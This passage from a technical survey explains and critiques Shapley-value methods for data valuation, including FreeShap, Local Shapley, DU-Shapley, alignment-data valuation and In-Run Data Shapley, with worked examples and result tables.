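Sampling noise probably lowers these figures somewhat, but a rank correlation near 0.5 is still too low to base payments on. They also found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracies of kernel regression and fine-tuning as the training set grew from 1 to 1,000 examples. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two methods become more accurate with more data.

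The FreeShap paper's main argument for Shapley values over LOO is that their signs, which people use to decide whether an example helps or harms, are more stable. The paper tests this by placing each of 50 examples in five different samples of training data and counting how many change sign at least once. With 500 to 2,000 training examples, between 38% and 100% did so under LOO, and between 18% and 66% under FreeShap. Five random signs would disagree 94% of the time, so in most of these tests the sign of a LOO score was about as unstable as a random one. Under FreeShap, an average of 42% of the examples still changed sign, so a single negative score is a poor reason to delete an example.

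Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels to test whether FreeShap could find the errors. It found them earlier than three gradient-based methods did in seven of eight experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They also ran FreeShap on 25,000 film reviews, and on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with 1,000 reviews.

The results for choosing training data are more mixed. On the MR reviews, fine-tuning BERT on the top 10% by FreeShap raised accuracy by 22 percentage points over the model without fine-tuning, compared with 15 points for a random 10%. But a random 8% gained 20 points, so part of that gap is probably noise, and with 2% of the data, FreeShap and random selection did equally well. Llama 2 gained 25 points from the top 10% and 20 from a random 10%. Discarding the lowest-ranked examples had no clear advantage over discarding random ones. Wang and colleagues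 suspect that truncation is the reason, because it bases the values mostly on small subsets, while discarding a few examples leaves a large one.

FreeShap needs access to the model's gradients and, like KNN-Shapley, keeps the features fixed. It so far covers only classification, because text generation produces a sequence of words that depend on each other. NASH, a method for choosing training subsets, uses FreeShap values.

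### Only the points that matter to a prediction

The kernel makes each subset cheaper but does not reduce the number of subsets. *Local Shapley* reduces it by valuing only the training points that matter to a given validation example $t$. It calls them the support set $N(t)$ and finds them with one model trained on the full dataset. The definition depends on the kind of model:

- In a decision tree, the support consists of the training points that reach the node just above the leaf where $t$ ends up.
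- In a support vector machine with a smooth kernel, it consists of the points whose kernel similarity to $t$ is at least 0.5.
- In a graph neural network, where each layer passes information between linked nodes, it consists of the nodes within as many links of $t$ as the network has layers.

The method then replaces the utility $v_t(S)$ with $v_t(S\cap N(t))$. Points outside the support become null players with a value of zero, and the game shrinks from $2^N$ subsets to $2^{|N(t)|}$.

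To limit the error, suppose that each outside point $u$ can change the marginal contribution of a support point $z$ by at most $\ell_z(u)$, and that several outside points together change it by at most the sum. In a random order, $u$ can affect what $z$ adds only if it arrives before $z$, which happens half the time. Therefore

$$|\phi_z-\phi_z^{\text{local}}|\le\frac12\sum_{u\notin N(t)}\ell_z(u).$$

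With 990 outside points and a limit of 0.00001 for each, the error is at most 0.005. This would be small compared with 0.1, the average value of ten support points that share a utility of 1.

It is hard to show that the limits are this small. The paper points to stable learners, such as regularised logistic regression, for which one point's effect on another's contribution fades as the subset grows. But the same $\ell_z(u)$ has to hold for every subset, including the smallest, where stability does little to limit that effect. The bound also covers only points inside the support. A point outside is assigned zero whatever its true value, with no limit on the error.

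Sharing trained models further reduces the number of trainings. One model trained on $S$ can update the value of every point in the support, with a positive weight for members of $S$ and a negative weight for the others. Validation examples with overlapping supports can also share models. For the supports $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$, valuing each point separately takes 48 trainings. Using each model for all the points in a support takes 16, and sharing the four subsets of $\{2,3\}$ reduces this to 12. The paper proves that no exact method can use fewer trainings without prior information about the utility.

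For larger supports, a sampling version draws random subsets and assigns each one to the first validation example whose support contains it. This estimator is unbiased only if all the supports have the same size, though the paper calls it unbiased without that condition. The chance of drawing a subset depends on the support of the first example, but when another example reuses the subset, its weight is calculated as if it had been drawn from that example's support. With supports $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, handled in that order, the subset $\{1\}$ counts three times as much as it should in the second example's game. Nearest-neighbour supports have equal sizes, but those of trees, kernels and graphs generally do not.

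The table compares this sampling version with truncated permutation sampling. Both ran until another 100 samples changed the estimates by less than 5% on average.

| Model and data | Training points | Truncated sampling | *Local Shapley* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours, digits | 1,000 | 8,085 s, 65.1 million trainings | 88 s, 0.9 million |
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 105 | 250 s, 0.5 million | 111 s, 0.2 million |
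| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 398 | 2,790 s, 4.9 million | 251 s, 0.4 million |
| Graph network, citations between papers | 1,708 | 122,264 s, 23.8 million | 7,241 s, 1.7 million |

The largest speedup, 92 times, was for a nearest-neighbour model, but this matters less because such models already have fast exact algorithms. For the graph network, the speedup was 17 times over truncated sampling and 28 times over untruncated sampling. The 28-fold speedup came from restricting the subsets to the support (a factor of 4.4), using each model for every point in a support (2.8) and sharing models between validation examples (2.2). Valuing 1,708 nodes still took 1.7 million training runs.

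The graph network's values also agreed least with sampled values for the full game, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.84 for nearest neighbours. All the nodes, including those far from the validation example, influence the network's shared parameters. In-Run Data Shapley took 144 seconds on the same network, with a correlation of 0.34. The support must also suit the model. When the graph network's supports were based on similar features instead of links, the correlation fell to about 0.1.

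The paper acknowledges that in densely connected networks, a training point's influence may not fade as the subset grows. It suggests enlarging the support in such cases, but this means training on more subsets. For ordinary deep networks, it proposes using the training points with the most similar internal representations as the support, but its experiments do not include such a network.

### Whole datasets as players

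In many data markets, the contributors are hospitals or companies with thousands of records each. The value of a contributor's dataset is not the sum of the values of its records. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three owners. The first has a record $x_1$, the second has $x_2$, and the third has two copies of $x_2$. The utility is 1 if the pooled data contain both kinds of record, and 0 otherwise. Adding up record values would give the third owner twice as much as the second. But the extra copy never raises the utility, so when the owners are the players, the second and third have the same Shapley value, 1/6 each, and the first has 2/3.

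With $I$ owners, the exact formula still needs $2^I$ trained models, about a million for 20 owners. DU-Shapley replaces the coalitions with random samples from the other owners' pooled records:

$$\psi_i=\frac1I\sum_{k=0}^{I-1}\bigl[u(D^{(k)}\cup D_i)-u(D^{(k)})\bigr].$$

Here $D_i$ is the dataset of owner $i$, and $D^{(k)}$ is a random sample $k$ times the average size of the other owners' datasets. Suppose a clinic has 50 records and nine other clinics have an average of 100 each. The formula measures how much the 50 records add to random samples of 0, 100, 200, ..., 900 records, and averages the ten results. This takes about $2I$ trainings per owner, or about 800 in total with $I = 20$ owners.

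Because all coalition sizes carry equal weight, when there are many owners the amount of data in a random coalition is distributed almost uniformly between zero and the full total. DU-Shapley is exact if the utility depends only on the number of records and all datasets are the same size. If their sizes differ, the proved error bound grows with the variance of the sizes and shrinks roughly as $\log I/I$. A few very large or very small datasets can make the approximation poor.

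Differences in content matter as well as differences in size. A real coalition of two hospitals contains only those hospitals' patients, while a random sample of the same size mixes patients from all the others. In the example with three owners, rounding sample sizes down gives the second owner 1/9 on average and the third 1/6. DU-Shapley therefore breaks the symmetry axiom in this small game, though the theory guarantees accuracy only for many owners.

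Garrido-Lucero and colleagues tested it against exact values for 10 and 20 owners, using logistic regression and boosted trees that they trained for only 20 steps. They gave permutation sampling the same computing budget. With 20 owners, its mean squared error was 0.0006 on census data and 0.004 on bank data, compared with 0.004 and 0.06 for permutation sampling. On a dataset of song release years, the errors were closer, at 0.0007 and 0.001.

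These are good results for a very small budget. But the error of permutation sampling keeps falling as the budget grows, while most of the error in DU-Shapley is a bias that more computation does not remove. On the bank data, sampling would need about 15 times as many orders to match DU-Shapley's accuracy. The extra computing time may well be worthwhile for an occasional payment to 20 hospitals.

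They also divided three datasets among 100 owners, too many to compute exact values. On images, removing the top 15% by DU-Shapley lowered accuracy to 55%, compared with 59% for sampled Data Shapley and 60% for random removal. DU-Shapley is meant to approximate Data Shapley, so outperforming it is not evidence of an accurate approximation. The more likely explanation is that the sampled values were noisy.

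### When formulas for many owners become accurate

Each owner's value shrinks as more owners share the total, so an error that shrinks as $\log I/I$ may not be small relative to that value. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* determines how fast the value shrinks. It keeps one owner's dataset fixed and adds other owners at random from a common population. It describes each record by a list of features and assumes that the utility is a smooth function of the average features of the pooled data.

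Adding $n_i$ records to a coalition with $n_S$ records moves this average a fraction $n_i/(n_S+n_i)$ of the way towards the new owner's average. A coalition of $k$ other owners has about $k\bar n$ records, where $\bar n$ is the average dataset size, and its average features are close to those of the whole population. For large $k$, the owner's marginal contribution is therefore about $n_ic_i/(k\bar n)$. The number $c_i$ measures how far the owner's data differ from the population in a direction that changes the utility. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives

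$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac1I\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{I-1}\right).$$

For an owner with 50 records, an average of 25 and $c_i=0.1$, this gives about 0.010 with 100 owners and 0.0015 with 1,000.

The sum in brackets grows like $\log I$, so the value shrinks as $\log I/I$. The earlier error bound for DU-Shapley shrinks at the same rate, so it could not rule out an error as large as the value. Under the new assumptions, the error of DU-Shapley shrinks as $1/I$, and its relative error as $1/\log I$. DU-Shapley therefore becomes accurate very slowly, since going from 100 to 10,000 owners only halves $1/\log I$. For permutation sampling, the analysis guarantees a vanishing relative error if the number of orders grows faster than $I^2/(\log I)^2$, although fewer may be enough.

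The result has two important restrictions. An owner whose data look just like everyone else's has $c_i=0$, and the result does not cover the relative error for such an owner. The utility also depends only on the mix of records and not on how many there are, so doubling every record leaves it unchanged. The utility in the first DU-Shapley proofs depended mainly on the amount of data, whereas real training depends on both the mix and the amount.

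In a simulation with up to 3,500 owners, estimates from DU-Shapley and two sampling methods moved closer to the formula as the number of owners grew, which agreed with the theory. But the simulation trained no models. Its utility was a simple function of 30 features, chosen to make the fixed owner's data stand out, and it compared the estimates with the formula rather than with exact Shapley values.

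### Adding up the effects of preference datasets

Exact Shapley values can be impractical to compute for language models even with a handful of data sources, because each coalition of sources may need its own alignment run. In alignment training, a model learns from prompts with two responses, one of which people preferred. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) train one model per source and calculate how every combination of sources would rank responses.

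The method applies to direct alignment algorithms such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Their training loss depends on the model $\pi$ only through how much more it raises the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to a reference model. Tamine and colleagues train on one source after another, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. Each loss then depends only on the change made in that stage, so the best change for a source is the same whatever came before it. The changes add up, and their order does not matter.

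One training run per source is enough to measure these changes. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model and $\pi_i$ the model trained on source $i$ alone. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under coalition $S$ is

$$s_S(x,y)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

It equals the log-probability under the sequentially trained model, apart from a constant shared by all responses to that prompt. Suppose the base model finds responses A and B equally likely. Training on source 1 alone makes A three times as likely as B, and training on source 2 alone makes B twice as likely as A. Training on both makes A $3\times\frac12=1.5$ times as likely as B.

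Because of the unknown constant, the utility can depend only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It could be, for example, the share of held-out pairs in which the model ranks the preferred response higher. Suppose people prefer A, and a tie counts as half. The utility is then 0.5 for the base model, 1 with source 1, 0 with source 2, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are 0.75 for source 1 and −0.25 for source 2, although adding source 1 alone raises the utility by 0.5 and adding source 2 alone lowers it by 0.5.

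Although the scores are additive, the utility is not, because it depends on a ranking that changes only when one response overtakes another. Exact Shapley values therefore still require the utility of every coalition. With 20 sources, the method needs 20 alignment runs instead of 1,048,575, but it must still calculate 1,048,576 utilities. Each takes fairly little compute once the 21 models have scored a fixed set of responses, and permutation sampling can reduce the number of utilities needed.

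The reconstruction is exact only if every stage reaches a best solution that is unique up to a constant for each prompt. That would require each source to contain, for every prompt, comparisons that link all possible responses, but real sources cover only a tiny fraction of them. DPO also has no finite best solution if one response always wins, and real training stops early. Tamine and colleagues therefore check on several base models whether the order of the sources matters and whether the reconstructed scores match those of models trained on several sources in turn. They defined the utility with a reward model, a separate model that rates responses, and the sources' values varied with the reward model they used.

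Even a perfect reconstruction describes sequential training, which differs from training on the pooled data. For example, if two sources are identical, pooling them gives the same best solution as either alone, because the proportions of the comparisons stay the same. Training on one and then the other applies the same change twice, so the model favours the preferred responses more strongly than either source alone would justify.

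## Attribution inside a single training run

Retraining-based Data Shapley trains many models only to compute its values, which describe a learning algorithm in general rather than one particular model. A company that has spent months training a language model usually wants to know which data shaped that model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces In-Run Data Shapley to answer this question. The method divides the model's progress at each training step among the examples used in that step, so there is no need to train a second model.

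### One update as a game

A neural network learns through a long series of small updates. For update $t$, the training program draws a batch $B_t$ of examples and computes the gradient $g_z$ of the training loss for each example $z$ at the current parameters $w_t$. It then moves the parameters to

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B_t}g_z.$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ here includes the division by the batch size. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its plain form.

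In-Run Data Shapley treats each update as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset $S$ is the fall in loss on a validation example $z'$ when only the gradients of $S$ enter the update:

$$v_t(S)=\ell(w_t,z')-\ell\Bigl(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}g_z,\;z'\Bigr).$$

With this sign convention, a positive value means that the example lowered the validation loss. The paper's formulas subtract in the opposite order, which would give helpful examples negative values, but its results describe harmful examples as having negative values. Everything below uses the convention from the results.

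An example outside the batch is a null player and gets zero for that update. We value an example over the whole run by adding up its values from all the updates. By linearity, this sum is its Shapley value for the summed utility $\sum_t v_t(S)$. By the efficiency axiom, the values of all the examples add up to the total fall in validation loss over the run.

The utility uses the batches and other random choices that actually occurred, so it contains no training noise. Every update in the summed utility starts from $w_t$, which the whole training set produced. A run on $S$ alone would have reached different parameters, so the sum is not the loss change over such a run, although the paper describes it that way.

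### Gradients instead of subsets

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, far too many to evaluate at every update. Fortunately, a single update changes the model so little that a simple formula predicts its effect well. Let $h$ be the gradient of the validation loss at $w_t$. To first order, the fall in validation loss is

$$v_t(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}h\cdot g_z.$$

Each example adds the same amount to every subset, so its Shapley value is that amount:

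$$\phi_z\approx\eta_t\,h\cdot g_z.$$

The value is positive if a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the validation loss, and negative if that step raises the validation loss.

Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed this sum of dot products in 2020, as the ideal version of TracIn. They considered it infeasible to compute, so they used a few saved checkpoints and only the parameters of the last layer. The Shapley value adds little at first order, because an example's marginal contribution is the same in every subset. Any weighted average of those contributions therefore gives the same number, including leave-one-out (LOO) within the batch. Gradient Shapley also credits examples with the effect of their gradient steps, but it needs a separate pass over the data for each random order.

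The second-order version takes account of interactions within the batch. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the validation loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, and let $G_S$ be the sum of the gradients in $S$. Then

$$v_t(S)\approx\eta_t\,h\cdot G_S-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,G_S^\top H\,G_S.$$

Multiplying out the last product gives one term for each example and one for each pair. A pair's term appears only when both examples are in the subset. In a random order, each of the two is equally likely to arrive second and complete the pair, so each gets half of the term. The result is

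$$\phi_z\approx\eta_t\,h\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j.$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w=0$, and a validation loss of $\frac12(1-w)^2$, so $h=-1$ and $H=1$. The learning rate is 0.1, and the batch contains examples $a$ and $b$ with gradients of −2 and −1.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order value | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Second-order correction | −0.030 | −0.015 | −0.045 |
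| Second-order value | 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.255 |

The update moves $w$ to 0.3, and the validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.245. This drop of 0.255 equals the second-order sum exactly because the loss has no higher-order terms. We can also check the value of $a$ directly. Adding $a$ lowers the loss by 0.18 if it comes first and by 0.16 if it comes after $b$, so its value is the average, 0.17.

If $b$ is replaced with a copy of $a$, the second-order value of each copy is 0.16, a little less than the 0.18 that $a$ would get alone in the batch. The first-order values stay at 0.2 each. So the second-order term makes similar examples share credit, but only slightly, because one small step on one copy still leaves plenty of loss for the other to reduce. In the earlier example with retrained models, the second copy added nothing.

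### Dot products without gradients

Ordinary training computes only the sum of the gradients in a batch, which is much faster than computing them one at a time. In-Run Data Shapley needs a separate dot product for each example. GPT-2 small, the language model used in the paper, has 124 million parameters, so 16 separate gradients would contain about 2 billion numbers.

The "ghost dot-product" gets the same results without forming those gradients. Consider a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $s=aW$. Let $b$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to $s$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients from the last layer back to the first, produces $b$ for every example anyway. The gradient for the weight in row $j$ and column $k$ is $a_jb_k$. If $a'$ and $b'$ are the same quantities for the validation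 example, the dot product of the two weight gradients is

$$\sum_{j,k}(a_jb_k)(a'_jb'_k)=(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b').$$

For example, let the training example have $a=(1,2)$ and $b=(3,-1)$, and the validation example $a'=(2,1)$ and $b'=(1,1)$. The dot products $a\cdot a'$ and $b\cdot b'$ are 4 and 2, and their product is 8. Multiplying the full gradient matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives the same value, $6-2+6-2=8$. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the dot products take about 2,000 multiplications, while each full gradient has a million entries. Adding the results for all the layers gives $h\cdot g_z$.

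The method includes the validation example in the same backward pass as the training batch but leaves it out of the parameter update, so first-order values need no extra backward pass. The second-order term needs the product of $H$ and the batch's total gradient. This product is the same for every example in the batch, so one extra backward pass is enough.

The calculation is heavier for text because each layer processes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). The weight gradient is then a sum over tokens, so the ghost formula has to compare every token in one text with every token in the other. For texts of $T$ tokens, the formula saves memory only if the layer has more than $2T^2$ weights, or about 2.1 million for the paper's 1,024 tokens. The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small have 2.4 million each, but its attention layers have at most 1.8 million, so forming the attention gradients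 one layer at a time takes less memory.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that chooses between the two routes for each layer by estimating how much arithmetic each needs. Take a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, and 16 training texts to compare with one validation text. By the paper's formulas, the ghost route needs about a third as much arithmetic as the other route when the texts have 128 tokens, but two and a half times as much when they have 1,024.

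The published version of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* gives these speeds for GPT-2 small on one A100 graphics processor:

| Method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order values add about 8% to the training time, and second-order values take 2.2 times as long as ordinary training. The ghost method is 17 to 19 times faster than computing separate gradients, not over 30 times faster as the paper's text states. The speed depends on choosing the validation examples before training starts. Valuing the data for a new question afterwards requires saved checkpoints, and the results can depend heavily on which ones are used.

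### What the values found in the Pile

The researchers trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources, after removing the copyrighted parts. They first tested how well the formulas predicted the effect of a single update on random subsets of a batch. The first-order formula was off by less than 5% on average at a learning rate of 0.001 and less than 10% at 0.0001. The second-order formula was off by less than 2% and 4%, respectively. These averages exclude the most extreme fifth of cases, where the true change was often close to zero. The published version also compares first-order values with estimates from 1,000 random orders of one batch. It reports a root mean squared error of about 0.0003 and a rank correlation above 0.94 for the first-order approximation.

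All of these figures measure fidelity to the one-update game. They don't show that the values resemble those from retraining, and the low correlation in the *Local Shapley* experiment with a graph network suggests that the two can differ a lot.

In the main experiment, the researchers took a random part of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens and valued texts by their effect on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 with about 25% fewer updates. Filtering with influence functions, which approximate LOO from the final model, also sped up training, though slightly less.

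This is a useful result for a dataset that had already gone through several rounds of cleaning. However, the data can be filtered only after the first training run, so the saving is worthwhile only if the cleaned data will be used again. A negative value also does not prove that a text is of poor quality. Some of the removed texts were plainly noise, but others may just have differed from the validation set. When a run uses most texts only once, a text's value depends on a single update.

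For a validation text about mathematics, scientific papers accounted for far more of the total value than their share of the Pile. General web pages had positive values in the first few updates, then negative ones, and finally values near zero. This is probably because any English text helps a new model learn basic grammar and vocabulary, but after that only related material helps with mathematics.

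In another test, on copyright, the researchers had GPT-4 write new versions of three training texts, ranging from close copies to stories on a similar topic. They used each version as the validation example and recorded where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The table gives average ranks. BM25 is a standard search formula based on shared words.

| Validation text | BM25 | Influence function | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order |
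|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light rewrite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy rewrite | 1.6 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 32 |
| New story on a related topic | 20,917 | 292 | 145.6 | 141.6 |

The original ranked in the top 0.05% even for a story that only shared its topic. The paper concludes that training data contributes to outputs that don't resemble it, and that the data's owners should be compensated accordingly. The ranks support the first claim better than the second. They come from only three texts, and they don't measure how much a text contributed. A text could rank 142nd and still account for a negligible share of the fall in loss.

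### Models trained with Adam

The formulas assume plain SGD, but the researchers trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, as most developers of large models do. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). It moves each parameter in proportion to $m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam therefore takes smaller steps than SGD, relative to the gradient, for parameters whose gradients are consistently large. An example's gradient also affects later updates through the two averages.

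Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* that SGD-based scores are unreliable for models trained with Adam. They report several correlations, which measure different things.

| Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | Retraining-based values under SGD with retraining-based values under Adam |
| 0.11 | SGD-based In-Run scores with "true" contributions under Adam, or with scores from a separate Adam run |
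| 0.74 or 0.84 | SGD-based In-Run scores with the loss change after one real Adam step |
| Over 0.99 | Adam-aware In-Run scores with the loss change after one real Adam step |

The first correlation is between two sets of TMC-Shapley (truncated permutation sampling) estimates, not In-Run Data Shapley values. Ding and colleagues estimated values for the same model and data, once with each optimiser, and concluded that a training point's value depends on the optimiser. That is plausible, but they don't report how well two sets of estimates agree when both use Adam. Retraining noise alone might produce a correlation close to zero.

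The paper's abstract and a figure caption describe the correlation of 0.11 as a comparison with true contributions under Adam, but the experiments section describes a comparison between independent runs with the two optimisers. If the second description is right, the models also had different parameters during training, so the SGD formula is not the only cause of the low correlation.

The other two rows come from a more direct test. Ding and colleagues took real Adam steps within one run and measured the change in validation loss for each training example. SGD-based scores had a correlation of 0.84 with these changes, although the paper's introduction gives 0.74. Adam-aware scores had a correlation above 0.99, and it stayed above 0.96 across learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, while the SGD-based scores were less stable. SGD-based scores are therefore a rough approximation for a single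 Adam step, and a much better one than the 0.11 figure would lead readers to expect.

The Adam-aware version has to deal with the fact that an example's gradient enters both the numerator and the denominator of the update. The contributions of different examples then no longer simply add up. Ding and colleagues restore additivity with a fixed-state assumption. They treat the two averages from before the update as constants and ignore the small change that the new gradient makes to the denominator. With $A=\sqrt{v_{t-1}}+\epsilon$ (leaving out a standard correction for early updates), the score is

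$$\phi_z\approx\eta_t\,h\cdot\frac{c_1m_{t-1}+c_2g_z}{A}.$$

With the usual settings, $c_1$ is about 0.9 and $c_2$ about 0.1 after the first few dozen updates. Because the formula is linear in $g_z$ and the division by $A$ is the same for every example, the program can rescale the validation gradient once and avoid forming a gradient for each training example. GPT-2 small trained this way at 95% of normal speed with almost no extra memory. The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full Adam-aware formula, but only 0.75 in the first ten updates, when the averages are still changing quickly.

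The term with $m_{t-1}$ is a weakness. It is the same for every example in the batch, so it doesn't affect their ranking within it, but a batch of 16 counts it 16 times, so the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss. In a Shapley calculation, this term would belong to the empty set, because the parameters would keep moving with the old average even if no example took part. The term also raises the scores of examples that happened to be in the batch when the model was already improving.

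Ding and colleagues' practical tests are less convincing than the one-step test. They repeated the paraphrase experiment with a smaller model and about 1,000 training texts. When the validation text repeated part of the original, the original ranked 3.4 on average with Adam-aware scores and 166 with SGD-based ones. But *Data Shapley in One Training Run* also applied SGD formulas to a model trained with AdamW and ranked such originals first out of 320,000, so the optimiser alone cannot explain so large a difference.

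They also removed the lowest-scored film reviews from a training set of 5,000 and retrained a classifier. With Adam-aware scores and AdamW training, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points higher than after random removal. With SGD-based scores and SGD training, it was 2.6 to 5.2 points higher, though overall accuracy was lower than with AdamW. Since they never used SGD-based scores to filter data for AdamW training, the experiment does not test whether the mismatch matters in practice.

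### Looking past the next step

An example can lower the validation loss immediately and still make little difference to the final model, because the model may learn the same thing from later examples. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that follow an example's effect to the end of training. As ground truth, they use a form of leave-one-out (LOO) in which they remove one example from one update, repeat the rest of the run with the same batches, and measure the change in the final validation loss.

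For SGD, the standard approximation to this change is

$$\eta_t\,h_T\cdot\bigl[(I-\eta_{T-1}C_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}C_{t+1})\,g_z\bigr].$$

Here $h_T$ is the validation gradient at the end of training, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $C_s$ is the Hessian of the training loss at update $s$. Each bracketed factor describes how a later update shrinks or enlarges the effect of the original step. First-order In-Run Data Shapley leaves out these factors and uses the validation gradient at the original step.

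Deng and colleagues developed a version for AdamW that also tracks the example's effect on the two running averages, so it does not need the fixed-state assumption. The table gives rank correlations with the ground truth for models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW version | SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
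| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every setting, but the learning rate often mattered more. Both versions treat the effect of each update as linear, and the resulting error grows with step size and accumulates over the remaining updates. For examples used near the end of training, the AdamW version ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the digits.

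This is indirect evidence about In-Run Data Shapley, which targets neither LOO nor the final loss. It looks only one step ahead, which avoids the accumulated error but ignores everything that happens later. Deng and colleagues also chose training data by looking a set number of updates ahead. With the simple digit network, looking 5 updates ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The comparison included no horizon shorter than 2 updates, so it does not show how much worse a one-step score would have been.

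*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for MAGIC, another method that traces influence through the updates of a run. Over short windows of training, its scores predicted the effect of removing data and retraining. Over the full run, the calculation overflowed, and a version that capped the numbers did not predict this effect. Rankings from one run did not carry over to another, although some patterns for whole families of examples did.

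### Identical examples, different values

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* presents fairness as a main reason for using the Shapley value, since equally useful examples must get equal values. The symmetry axiom guarantees this only within a batch, because identical examples in different batches take part in different games.

Suppose a model starts at $w=0$ and has a loss of $\frac12(1-w)^2$ on the validation example and on two identical training examples. The learning rate is 0.5, and each batch contains one example. The first copy moves $w$ to 0.5, and the validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The second copy moves $w$ to 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.031. The table compares three ways of valuing the copies. The last two methods repeat the same schedule of updates, skipping any example that is missing.

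| Method | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| Shapley value with retraining | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.469 |
| LOO with retraining | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.188 |

In-Run Data Shapley gives the first copy four times as much value as the second. Swapping their order would swap their values. With retraining, the copies receive equal values because either one alone would lower the loss by 0.375. In-Run Data Shapley measures the second copy's effect only after the first has moved the parameters away from $w=0$.

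The two copies have different effects in the summed game, so no axiom fails here. The difficulty is that this game treats the order of the data as part of each example's contribution. This can be an advantage when diagnosing a particular model, and the researchers consider it one. Wang, Song and colleagues go on to study how the influence of the same data depends on when the model sees it in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*.

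Attribution inside a single run is harder to defend as a basis for payments. Average values in the Pile experiment moved towards zero as training progressed, so an owner whose text came late would probably earn less than one with an identical text near the start. Fixing the random choices makes the values repeatable for one run, but another shuffle of the same data would give different values. These differences should partly average out for owners with thousands of texts, or when training passes over the data many times. They matter most for an owner with a few texts in a run that uses each text once.

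The same problem had already come up in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Usually only some of them take part in each round. The federated Shapley value, proposed in 2020, divides each round's improvement among that round's participants and adds up the results. Fan and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that two participants with the same data can get different totals only because the server selected them in different rounds.

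Their fix uses a table with a row for each round and a column for each subset of participants. Each round of training fills in only the entries for subsets of the participants selected in that round. Fan and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, the table is approximately low-rank, meaning a few underlying patterns account for nearly all of it. They can therefore estimate the missing entries from the known ones and value every participant in every round.

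The equivalent fix for In-Run Data Shapley would value every training example at every update, including updates that did not use it. The first-order version would need only more dot products, but computing them for a whole pretraining dataset at every update would take far longer than the training itself. TracIn's practical version computes them for all the training examples at a few checkpoints. It scores every example with the same parameters, so identical examples always get identical scores, which TracIn's ideal version does not guarantee.

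## Weighting subset sizes differently: Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf

The Shapley value weights every subset size equally, and only the efficiency axiom requires this. Without it, we can choose any non-negative weights $p_0,\dots,p_{N-1}$ that sum to 1, and the result is a semivalue:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}p_s\,\phi_i^s,$$

where $\phi_i^s$ is the average marginal contribution of point $i$ to subsets of size $s$. Three well-known values differ only in these weights:

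- The Shapley value has $p_s=1/N$ for every size.
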